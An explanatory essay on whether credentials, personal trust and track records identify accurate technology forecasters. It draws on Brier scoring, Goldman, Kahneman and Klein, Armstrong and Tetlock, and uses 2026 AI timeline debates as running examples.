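# Do credentials and personal acquaintance signal accurate technology forecasts?

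## The question, the signals and how forecasts are scored

A technology forecast states what a technology will be able to do by a certain date, or how likely it is to do so. Governments, investors and voters rely on such forecasts, but most of them cannot check the reasoning, because that requires understanding the technology, its costs and how similar technologies developed. Instead, they ask where the forecaster works, what he or she has published or run, and whether anyone they trust vouches for him or her. The evidence on whether these checks identify more accurate forecasters is spread across psychology, finance, management research and the history of technology.

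Take someone listening to a podcast in late November 2026. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has two guests, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. As Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises their dispute, it turns on whether AI will speed up its own development so much that it surpasses every human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation, the date he thinks as likely to prove too early as too late, is 2040. (The two milestones are not quite the same, so the gap of thirteen years exaggerates the disagreement somewhat.)

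Both men are insiders, and their jobs do little to distinguish them. Even people with the same employer may disagree. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* is a conversation between two researchers at the institute whose timelines for key milestones differ by factors of two or three. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, non-experts who want to know when AGI will arrive have "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses" to ask.

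### What listeners go by

A credibility signal is an observable fact about a person that others use to guess how accurate that person's forecasts will be. Credentials here include academic standing (degrees, rank, publications, citations and years in a field) and management experience (having run a company, a laboratory or a public agency). Acquaintance means knowing a forecaster personally or professionally, along with the trust that develops from this. A friend's recommendation passes that trust on to someone who doesn't know the forecaster.

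The AI debate of autumn 2026 has examples of both signals. The introduction to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) presents the guest as head of the Alignment Research Center, former head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and former leader of alignment work at OpenAI. The forecast comes after these credentials and gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Few listeners can evaluate that probability, though all of them can evaluate the list of posts. Two months earlier, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) had introduced three guests as "some of the most insightful AI researchers I know", which uses personal acquaintance as a recommendation.

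People also use signals to discount a forecaster. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) opens with a reader's response to Patel's prediction of superintelligence by 2030. The reader asked whether Patel had "a real job" in which he used AI every day, a question about the forecaster that did not address his argument. The reader also offered some evidence that did address it, which was that AI at the reader's own workplace did not perform as the argument would suggest.

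The alternative to all of these signals is a track record, meaning a person's past forecasts scored against what happened. It measures accuracy directly, while the other signals may or may not correlate with accuracy. However, a track record is much harder to find than a curriculum vitae.

### Two questions that are easy to confuse

"Do credentials matter?" can mean whether domain experts forecast better than laypeople, or whether domain experts with higher standing forecast better than those with lower standing. Domain experts here are people trained or working in the field that a forecast is about. The answer to the first question can be yes even if the answer to the second is no. As an example with invented figures, suppose eight people answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about future technology.

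| Person | Papers published | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 200 | 71 |
| Expert B | 150 | 75 |
| Expert C | 100 | 69 |
| Expert D | 50 | 73 |
| Layperson E | 0 | 58 |
| Layperson F | 0 | 61 |
| Layperson G | 0 | 57 |
| Layperson H | 0 | 60 |

The experts average 72 correct answers and the laypeople 59, so expertise helps. But publication counts don't help in choosing among the experts, since the most published comes third and the least published second. Someone who relied on Expert A would, on average, do far better than by picking a layperson at random, but slightly worse than by picking an expert at random.

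The podcast listener faces the second question, since both guests are experts. So does an investor choosing between two founders with doctorates, or a minister choosing between the views of two professors on the same committee. Even solid evidence that experts forecast better than the public does not help them decide which expert to believe.

### Scoring a probability

Counting correct answers ignores how confident forecasters were. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a review written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a forecaster whose predictions come true half the time. That is a good result if the forecaster claimed 50% confidence in each prediction, but a bad one if they claimed 90%. Researchers therefore prefer forecasts stated as probabilities, which they can compare with outcomes in two related ways.

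Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). When the stated chance was 80% or more, rain fell about half the time. The forecasters had some ability to predict rain, since it was much rarer after low forecasts than after high ones, but they were overconfident.

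A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell the wet days from the dry ones. The score that Brier proposed in the same paper takes account of both calibration and the ability to tell those days apart.

To compute the Brier score, write the forecast as a probability p between 0 and 1, and the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Take the squared gap, and average over all n questions:

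Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

On this scale, which University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* also uses, 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible result, and lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so the original scale runs from 0 to 2 and its figures are twice as large.)

Suppose one forecaster gives a new battery a 90% chance of reaching the market by 2030, and another gives it 60%. If it does, the first scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If it does not, the first scores 0.9² = 0.81 and the second 0.6² = 0.36. The bolder forecaster's score is therefore better by 0.15 if the battery reaches the market and worse by 0.45 if it does not. One battery cannot show who is the better forecaster, but over many questions with these same forecasts, the bolder forecaster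 scores better only if more than three in four of the events occur.

Squaring the gap gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they actually believe. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself". A simpler rule would award the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, so that 80% on an event that happens earns 0.8 points. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a website that runs forecasting questions, uses this rule as an example of one that is not "proper", meaning that it does not reward honesty. Someone who believes in a 70% chance and reports p can expect 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) points, which is 0.3 + 0.4p. This rises with p, so they do best by reporting 100%. Under the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which equals (p − 0.7)² + 0.21 and is smallest when they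 report 70%.

Other proper scoring rules exist, and they can rank forecasters differently. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares six sets of forecasts for a football match that Brazil wins. The best set is obvious, but identifying the second best requires a formula. In practice, the choice of questions probably matters more than the choice of rule. Muehlhauser points out that people who forecast sport or the weather may have better Brier scores than people who forecast rare disasters simply because their questions are easier. Scores rank forecasters fairly only when everyone answers the same or nearly the same questions. It also helps to score a simple mechanical method on those questions for comparison, such as a no-change forecast, which assumes that things stay as they are.

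### Correlation

Most studies of credibility signals report a correlation, r, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures move together. If r is 1, the points on a graph lie exactly on a rising straight line, and if r is −1, they lie exactly on a falling one. If r is 0, a straight line doesn't help predict one measure from the other. When a study measures accuracy by Brier score, a good signal has a negative correlation with the score, because lower scores mean more accurate forecasts.

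When the correlation between standing and accuracy is small, standing is a weak guide to which of two experts is more accurate. If both follow bell curves and two experts are picked at random, the one with higher standing is more accurate about 56% of the time when r = 0.2, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When r = 0.5, the figure is 67%.

A correlation also depends heavily on who is in the sample. In the invented table, papers and correct answers correlate at 0.81 among all eight people but at exactly zero among the four experts. The 0.81 comes entirely from the difference between experts and laypeople, so it is no reason to trust the most published expert over the others. A sample can also understate a real correlation if everyone in it is similar on the signal, an effect known as range restriction.

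### Why technology forecasts are hard to score

Technology forecasts can take decades to check, unlike weather forecasts, which can be checked the next day. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their median date as 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. If that is about right, anyone choosing among those experts today will have to act on that choice long before the outcome shows which of them were accurate. Researchers can score the same people on questions that close within a year, but then they have to assume that skill at one-year forecasts carries over to twenty-year forecasts.

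Vague wording also makes some forecasts hard to score. Muehlhauser's collection includes some that are easy to check, such as a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It also includes a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The early internet might fulfil that forecast in any of several decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if the right data are missing. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two sources that researchers later found disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

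Recent forecasts still have this problem. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, which unusually grades its own predictions every year, ended its October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), objects that the prediction doesn't define AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute did define it, as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. But the answer to the institute's forecasting question still depends on whether most of its panel will agree that such a system exists.

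Graders also have discretion. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report* graded its ten predictions from the previous year as two hits, three misses and five partly right. The score for half of them therefore depends on how much credit a partly right prediction gets. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the measurable predictions in their scenario of AI progress and concluded that reality was moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, and the median was 84%. They disclosed all three figures and explained which they preferred, which is more than most forecasters do, but a less scrupulous grader could have reported only the most flattering one.

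Another problem is the shortage of resolved questions, those whose answers are now known. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website and not a research study, had graded five of its eleven prominent forecasts by early September 2026. Four of those were wrong, each made by a different person. One question per person is not a track record, and ten would be a weak one. If one forecaster is right 70% of the time and another 60%, a difference worth knowing about, the weaker one will still tie or win about 40% of the time on ten unrelated questions. Questions about AI are seldom unrelated, because one breakthrough can settle several at once, so ten of them may provide only as much information as four or five unrelated ones.

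Without a written record, people rely on memory, and they remember hits more readily than misses. The mathematician John Allen Paulos named this the Jeane Dixon effect, after an American astrologer. The St. Louis Beacon's *Just how good are the odds-makers?* (2010) recounts that in 1956 Dixon forecast that a Democrat would win the 1960 election and be assassinated or die in office, a forecast that made her famous after John F. Kennedy's murder. Her admirers tend to leave out her 1960 forecast that Kennedy would lose, which the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope reports.

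Experiments also find that people remember predictions that came true better than those that did not. In *Psychological factors in precognitive dream experiences* (Watt, Ashley and colleagues, 2014), 85 people read a student's diary containing eight prophetic dreams, four of which came true. Readers later recalled an average of 2.09 of the dreams that came true and 0.86 of those that did not. Sceptics about the paranormal showed the same bias as believers.

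Forecasters misremember their own predictions too. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) asked students in Israel to estimate the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. After the visits, the same students were asked, without warning, to recall their estimates. About three-quarters tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened. The share was 84% among those who answered after three to six months and 67% among those who answered after two weeks. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened.

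Two weeks is short compared with the decades a technology forecast can cover. A forecaster who sincerely remembers predicting a development may be wrong about having done so, and so may a friend who recommends the forecaster because of that supposed prediction.

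## Why credentials or personal trust could indicate accuracy, and why they could fail

A listener who cannot follow the technical argument between two experts still has to decide whom to believe. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether such a listener can ever have good reason to prefer one expert. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of the experts by others in the field (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He concluded that track records may be the best evidence, but that novices can seldom get them.

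### Goldman's five sources

A novice cannot check many of the statements in an expert's argument or tell how well they support the conclusion, but can notice whether experts answer each other's objections in a debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, Goldman takes this as a sign, though an inconclusive one, that the first knows more. Quick and fluent answers are weaker evidence, because practised debaters give those too.

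Agreement among experts counts only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of believing a claim if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Learning that this expert believes it doubles the odds that it is true. A second, equally reliable expert who agrees independently doubles the odds again. But if the second expert simply follows the first, he would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, so his agreement doesn't change the odds. Goldman shows that the same is true of followers who sometimes dissent, as long as they are no more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If ten experts all took a date from the same influential paper, their agreement may therefore be little more evidence than one expert's opinion.

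Goldman treats degrees, accreditation and work experience as appraisals by "meta-experts", people who judge the expertise of others. Examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners consider fundamental. Credentials are thus another form of agreement, and if a field's methods are unsound, its credentials show mastery of unsound methods. Credentials also seldom measure forecasting ability, since universities don't assess engineers' past predictions when awarding doctorates.

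Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is harder for outsiders to detect. Researchers competing for funds may habitually overstate their evidence, and someone choosing between two battery researchers will not discover this by comparing them.

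Goldman argues that novices can use track records even if they lack the expertise to grade answers when they are given, because hard questions can become easy with time. In 2000 only a specialist could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and check. If someone repeatedly gets such questions right, a novice can infer that they are an expert. The novice can then infer expertise in the students that proven experts train and the colleagues they vouch for.

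This is probably the best justification for relying on credentials, but it requires someone at the start of the chain whose accuracy outsiders could see. Astronomy has such people, whereas hardly anyone has a scored record of forecasting technology decades ahead. A professor's endorsement of a former student's forecasts may therefore rest on nothing an outsider could check.

Acquaintance is not on Goldman's list, but it can supply several of the items that are. A friend's recommendation is an appraisal, which is useful if the friend can tell good forecasters from bad ones. Knowing the forecaster personally may reveal their interests and past predictions. But Goldman, drawing on the philosopher Philip Kitcher, points out that scientists judge colleagues partly by comparing the colleagues' opinions with their own. If a friend in the field recommends a forecaster on that basis, a listener who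 treats their views as two separate opinions is counting one opinion twice.

### When experience produces skill

Whether years in a field should count depends on what a person could learn from them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of judgment, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under extreme time pressure. Yet in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition becomes reliable only when the environment is regular enough to offer valid clues and the person has had long practice in it, with quick and unambiguous feedback.

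Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, and researchers who interviewed them found that they used clues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Poker players also meet both conditions because good bets pay off over many hands, even though any single hand is uncertain. People who pick individual shares do not, because a share's price already reflects any public information that could help predict it. Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and their illness appeared to prove him right.

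In some professions, training helps but further experience does not. *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment* (Camerer and Johnson, 1991) reviewed research on predictions in areas such as university admissions, clinical assessment and reoffending. According to a summary by Hambrick (1998), statistical formulas often predicted better than experts. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at detecting lesions in abnormal lungs.

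Camerer and Johnson argue that experts can know a lot yet predict badly because they rely on rules in which the importance of one fact depends on another. An admissions officer might consider only applicants with both good grades and good test scores, while a formula would add the two with suitable weights. Rules like the officer's are easy to apply and easy to explain with a story. There are also many possible rules, since six facts about a case form 15 pairs. An expert can therefore usually find a combination that explains an outcome afterwards, though it may not help predict the next case. Knowing more makes this worse, because twelve facts form 66 pairs.

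Long-range technology forecasting offers very little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. Someone who makes one twenty-year forecast every year from the age of 30 learns the first result at 50 and has 16 results by 65. It is less clear how regular technological progress is. Some technologies, such as computer chips, have improved fairly steadily for decades, and forecasters can extrapolate from that. But breakthroughs are rare and differ from one another, so living through one may not prepare a forecaster well for the next.

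Experience may instead have made the forecaster good at a related task. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and believe it is the norm among professionals. Their example is a financial analyst who can judge whether a firm will do well commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, a battery chemist who runs hundreds of tests a year gets quick feedback on which materials work, but almost none on when electric lorries will outsell diesel ones. The chemist has earned a high reputation for judging materials, not for forecasting sales. An expert's confidence doesn't help listeners tell these skills apart, because success at the short-term task can make the expert feel sure about the long-term one.

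However, this argument concerns intuition. A forecaster who calculates a date from past growth rates doesn't need trained intuition, so the quality of the calculation matters more than years of experience in the field.

### The seer-sucker theory

The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong argued in *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (1980) that expertise improves forecasts of change only up to a low threshold, which people can reach quickly and easily. He argued that more expertise beyond that point does not improve accuracy and may reduce it. He therefore advised hiring the cheapest expert, though he expected "suckers" to keep paying for "seers" whatever the evidence.

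In one of the studies he cites, psychologists with doctorates, trainees and undergraduates listened to ten-minute interviews with three clients and predicted how each client would answer personality tests. The doctorate holders did no better than the trainees, but both groups beat the undergraduates. In another, 12 health professionals predicted how long 379 psychiatric patients would stay in hospital. Their accuracy ranged from 63% to 86%. If each of them judged all the patients, that spread is far too wide to be luck, so some were better forecasters than others. But those with more experience in psychology were no more accurate.

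Armstrong suspected that accuracy might fall as expertise rises because people who feel expert make less use of evidence against their views. He suggested that clients keep paying experts because an expert takes the blame if things go wrong. In one study in New York, 87% of the courts accepted psychiatrists' predictions of which mental patients would be dangerous, although numerous studies had found that psychiatrists could not predict this reliably.

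Most of this evidence comes from finance and psychology, including tasks in which Kahneman and Klein would not expect skill to develop. Share prices are an especially hard test. Armstrong did find three studies in which experts forecast slightly better, and two of them included technology forecasts. He acknowledged that the conditions under which his theory holds were not well known. The idea of a threshold fits technology forecasting better than the idea that expertise is useless. If there is a threshold, listeners should check whether someone knows the field at all and then ignore rank.

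### What a correlation is worth

Suppose instead that accuracy keeps rising with standing, and that the two are jointly normal, which roughly means that both follow bell curves and are related by a straight line. The earlier figures for how often the higher-standing of two people is the more accurate, 56% at r = 0.2 and 67% at r = 0.5, then come from the formula

P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Here arcsin(r) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is r. It is 0.201 at r = 0.2 and π/6 at r = 0.5.

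The formula comes from geometry. In standard units, the gap in accuracy between two people equals r times their gap in standing plus √(1 − r²) times a gap due to everything else. On a graph with the gap in standing on one axis and the gap due to everything else on the other, the possible pairs of people spread evenly in all directions around the centre. The person with higher standing is more accurate in two opposite wedges of a circle drawn around that centre. When r is 0, each wedge is a quarter of the circle, so the probability that this person is more accurate is one half. A positive correlation widens each wedge by arcsin(r).

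A large gap in standing is more informative than a small one. Suppose two people are two standard deviations apart in standing, about the distance between an average researcher and one in the top 2% or 3%. The person with higher standing then has a 61% chance of being the more accurate forecaster if the correlation between standing and accuracy is 0.2, and a 79% chance if it is 0.5.

A second formula gives the size of range restriction among experts, who tend to resemble each other on the signal. Let u be the spread of the signal among the experts divided by its spread in the full population. If r is the correlation in the full population, the correlation among the experts is

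r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The numerator is the spread in accuracy associated with the signal, and it shrinks in proportion to u. The denominator is the total spread in accuracy, which shrinks much less because most of it has other causes. With r = 0.5 and u = 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.15/0.879, or about 0.17. The chance of picking the more accurate of two people by the signal falls from 67% to 55%.

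Even if range restriction explains a weak correlation among experts, 0.17 is the relevant figure for a listener choosing between two of those experts. The larger figure, 0.5, matters to someone choosing from a wider group than the study covered. The formula also assumes that accuracy rises with standing at the same rate at every level. If accuracy stops rising above Armstrong's threshold, the correlation among experts who have passed it is zero, whatever it is in the population.

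### What acquaintance adds and distorts

A colleague may know things about a forecaster that a curriculum vitae doesn't show, such as whether they admit mistakes, exaggerate when talking to funders, or give later dates in private than in public. Experts who rate their peers and venture capitalists who back people they know could use such information, which outsiders cannot get.

The feeling of knowing someone is a poor guide to how much of this information a person has. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training using field tests and a personal interview. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and could predict how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted.

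Trust can also depend on the circumstances in which people deal with each other. Armstrong describes a 1958 experiment by Lloyd Strickland in which participants managed two subordinates. They could watch one and talk to him easily, but communicated poorly with the other. Both subordinates produced the same amount and quality of work, yet the managers trusted the distant one. They thought the closer one needed constant supervision because they credited his output to their own management. More contact reduced trust here, and the managers' trust did not reflect the subordinates' work.

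People also trust forecasters more when they like them or resemble them, regardless of accuracy. As a simple model, suppose someone's private information about forecasters' competence correlates with their accuracy at 0.5, and trust is the sum of this information and liking, which is unrelated to either. If information and liking vary equally, trust correlates with accuracy at 0.5/√2, or 0.35, and the more trusted of two forecasters is the more accurate about 62% of the time. If liking has twice the standard deviation of information, the correlation falls to 0.5/√5, or 0.22, and the probability to 57%. Trust would still do better than chance, but only because the model assumes fairly good private information.

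Consulting several acquaintances helps less than consulting the same number of independent forecasters, because friends often read the same authors and talk to the same people. Goldman points out that experts in one field commonly share influences even if they never influence each other directly. Suppose n people are equally accurate and the errors of any two correlate at ρ. Averaging their forecasts then reduces error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts would. With ρ = 0.5, five friends are equivalent to about 1.7 independent forecasts, and adding more friends can't raise that number above 2. Armstrong passes on a recommendation to use at least three independent experts, and preferably six to ten, but a circle of friends may not include that many.

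People are unlikely to notice the shortage. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends more on whether information is consistent than on whether it is good, so redundant and flimsy evidence can produce strong conviction. When five friends predict the same date for the same reason, their agreement is evidence of this kind.

### The forecaster who called it

Track records should be a safer guide, but most listeners know only part of a forecaster's record, usually the one prediction that made the forecaster famous. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can indicate poor judgment. They derive this from a formal model and report results consistent with it from two laboratory experiments and from economists' forecasts in the *Wall Street Journal*.

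Extreme events are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them. Those who get one right are therefore disproportionately people who overreact to striking clues and predict such events often. In an invented example, 80 forecasters are careful and 20 are reckless. Each reckless forecaster has a 30% chance of predicting a crash, whether or not one is coming. Each careful forecaster has a 5% chance when a crash is coming and a 1% chance otherwise. On average, four careful and six reckless forecasters will predict a given crash, so reckless forecasters make up 60% of those who get one crash right and 90% of those who get two in a row right.

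*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that, in the *Wall Street Journal* data, the analyst who correctly predicted the largest number of unusual movements in interest rates and inflation (six) had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts missed by 41.5%, compared with an average of 17.4% for the others. Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, came closest in the final period by predicting high inflation, after visiting a jeans maker who could not keep up with demand for $250 jeans. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods.

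How well this applies to technology depends on how predictable the extreme events are. If careful forecasters in the example could foresee half of all crashes, about 40 of them would predict each one, along with six reckless forecasters, and a correct prediction would be a good sign that a forecaster was careful. In NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang extends the warning to people who foresaw a disruptive technology, but the professional forecasts behind it were about interest rates and inflation. A bold forecast may also rest on information that others lack.

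A successful career in management can also be a misleading credential, because one success can bring the money and reputation that make the next one easier. *Underdogs and one-hit wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2023) shows that if early success improves later chances enough, someone who fails and then succeeds can have higher expected ability than someone who succeeds twice.

Even a complete set of forecasts can mislead if the grader looks only at dramatic outcomes. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and two forecasters with the same information. One used it perfectly, while the other, the "extremist", always added 2.5 to the correct forecast. Over all outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the perfect forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. Among only the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower average error,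 1.16 against 1.35.

The remedy is to start from everything a person forecast rather than from the events that happened. To judge someone who foresaw the smartphone, a listener would count how many of all the products that person expected to transform daily life actually did. Cautious forecasters also need a check, because the people closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall in Denrell and Fang's data, and anyone can match them by copying the conventional view. A fair test therefore compares a forecaster's score with that of the average forecast on the same questions.

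## Political experts and open forecasting tournaments

Some of the largest tests of this kind come from politics, where researchers have asked hundreds of people the same questions and waited to see who was right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began one such study in the mid-1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). From 2011 he helped run a larger one, the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament funded by the US intelligence community. Neither had much to do with technology, but both can show how the usual credibility signals relate to accuracy among well-qualified people.

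### Two decades of scored forecasts

Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, according to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review on Jason Collins's blog. Each question offered three outcomes. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Participants rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 10, with the three ratings totaling 10. Some questions were within their field and others were outside it.

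*Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports that Tetlock had 82,361 forecasts by 2003. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives the total as some 28,000, and *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000. The counts probably differ because each answer consisted of three probabilities, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,500. That is nearly 100 questions per person, a far longer record than most public forecasters have.

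Formal statistical models did best, well ahead of any group of people. Simple rules that extrapolated the recent past came next, slightly ahead of the average expert. The average expert slightly outperformed a "dart-throwing chimp", Tetlock's name for a forecaster who gives all three outcomes an equal chance. Undergraduates at Berkeley did much worse than the experts, but professionals forecasting outside their own field, whom Tetlock called dilettantes, did about as well as specialists.

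In the book, experts forecast better than laypeople, if students can stand in for laypeople. But among well-informed professionals, specialising in the subject of the question added little or nothing to accuracy. Tschoegl and Armstrong see this as support for the idea that expertise beyond a low level does little to improve forecasts. Armstrong had proposed that idea 27 years earlier, so he was not a neutral reviewer, but Tetlock's study was far larger than the ones he had relied on.

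### Degrees, experience and fame

None of the usual credentials separated the better experts from the worse ones. Gardner and Tetlock say that neither qualifications nor access to classified information made the difference, and Collins's review says the same of years of experience. In Gardner and Tetlock's view, forecasters gain most of what knowledge can give them by reading a good newspaper attentively. Beyond that, they describe the predictive value of doctorates, tenured professorships and Nobel Prizes as "disconcertingly close to zero". (The mention of Nobel Prizes is presumably rhetorical, since 284 people can't have included enough laureates to measure their advantage.)

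A sample of 284 people could have missed a small effect but not a large one, because a correlation of about 0.12 or more would normally be distinguishable from zero. At r = 0.12, the better-credentialed of two experts would be more accurate about 54% of the time, too small an advantage to make checking their degrees worthwhile. Range restriction may explain part of the result for doctorates, because most participants had one. It is a weaker explanation for experience, which probably varied more.

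Academic prestige did not signal better forecasts either. In his *New Yorker* review *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes Tetlock's conclusion that there is no reason to think contributors to top journals read emerging situations better than journalists or attentive readers of the *New York Times*. Fame may even be a bad sign, since LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter summary for investors, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that media prominence correlated with overconfidence.

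Tetlock explained to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, how this could happen. Suppose a producer must choose between two guests. One confidently tells a story about a coming fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia, while the other describes forces for and against a coup and concludes that things will probably stay as they are. The first makes better television. If producers keep choosing the more confident guest, the best-known experts will tend to be the most confident, whether or not appearing on television makes anyone overconfident.

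### What the comparison with chimps means

Many people took a harsher message from the book. The writer Jonah Lehrer, introducing an interview with Tetlock in *Wired*, wrote that the pundits had selected the right answer less than 33% of the time and that a chimp would have beaten the vast majority of them. The British politician Michael Gove used the book during the Brexit debate as a reason to doubt experts. But *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, rejects the claim that the book showed experts to be no better than chimps, and blames that claim on reviewers eager to expose false expertise.

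Part of the confusion arises because an expert can be right often and still score poorly. Suppose an expert always gives one outcome 90% and the other two 5% each. The squared errors for the three outcomes add up to 0.015 when the favourite occurs and 1.715 when it doesn't. The chimp, which gives each outcome an equal probability, scores 0.667 every time. The expert therefore has to be right about 62% of the time to match the chimp, although picking outcomes at random would be right only 33% of the time. An expert who is right 60% of the time knows a good deal about politics but scores worse than the chimp.

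Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when his experts were 90% confident of something, it happened about 70% of the time. In the example, that would be enough to beat the chimp, but overconfidence would lower the expert's score, because someone with the same knowledge who claimed 70% confidence would do better.

The design of the questions also favoured the chimp's random guesses. According to Collins's review, the economist Bryan Caplan objected that the questions were hard and had few possible answers. Knowing that an economy will not grow by a million per cent next year gave no advantage, because that was not an option. With easier questions, the experts would have done better against the chimp. But the objection does not explain why simple extrapolation rules did slightly better than the experts, since the rules were tested on the same questions.

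### Foxes and hedgehogs

The average also combines two kinds of expert who performed differently. Tetlock used a questionnaire about thinking styles to place participants on a scale from hedgehog to fox, terms he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs apply a favourite theory to every subject and express great confidence in it. Foxes combine ideas from different sources and doubt their own ability to forecast. They were better calibrated and better at telling what would happen from what would not. Gardner and Tetlock write that random guessing would have soundly beaten the hedgehogs, whereas the foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the extrapolation rule.

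This was a difference in how people thought rather than what they believed. Hedgehogs could be socialists or libertarians, and could expect prosperity or catastrophe. Their main error was predicting too much change. According to LeCompte, hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term questions in their own field, perhaps because knowing more gave them more material for defending a theory.

The two groups also learned differently from their mistakes. Tetlock used the odds that experts had stated in advance to calculate how far each outcome should change their minds. After a failed forecast, foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%. If a failure should reduce an expert's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would end up at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at 74%. After a successful forecast, foxes moved 60% of the way, about the same as after a failure, while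 hedgehogs moved 80%, about four times their share after a failure.

Hedgehogs defended their failed predictions by saying that they had nearly come true, that they would come true later, or that they had been the right mistakes to make because the opposite error would have been worse. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for such defences. Giving credit for near misses narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes, but only implausibly generous credit closed it.

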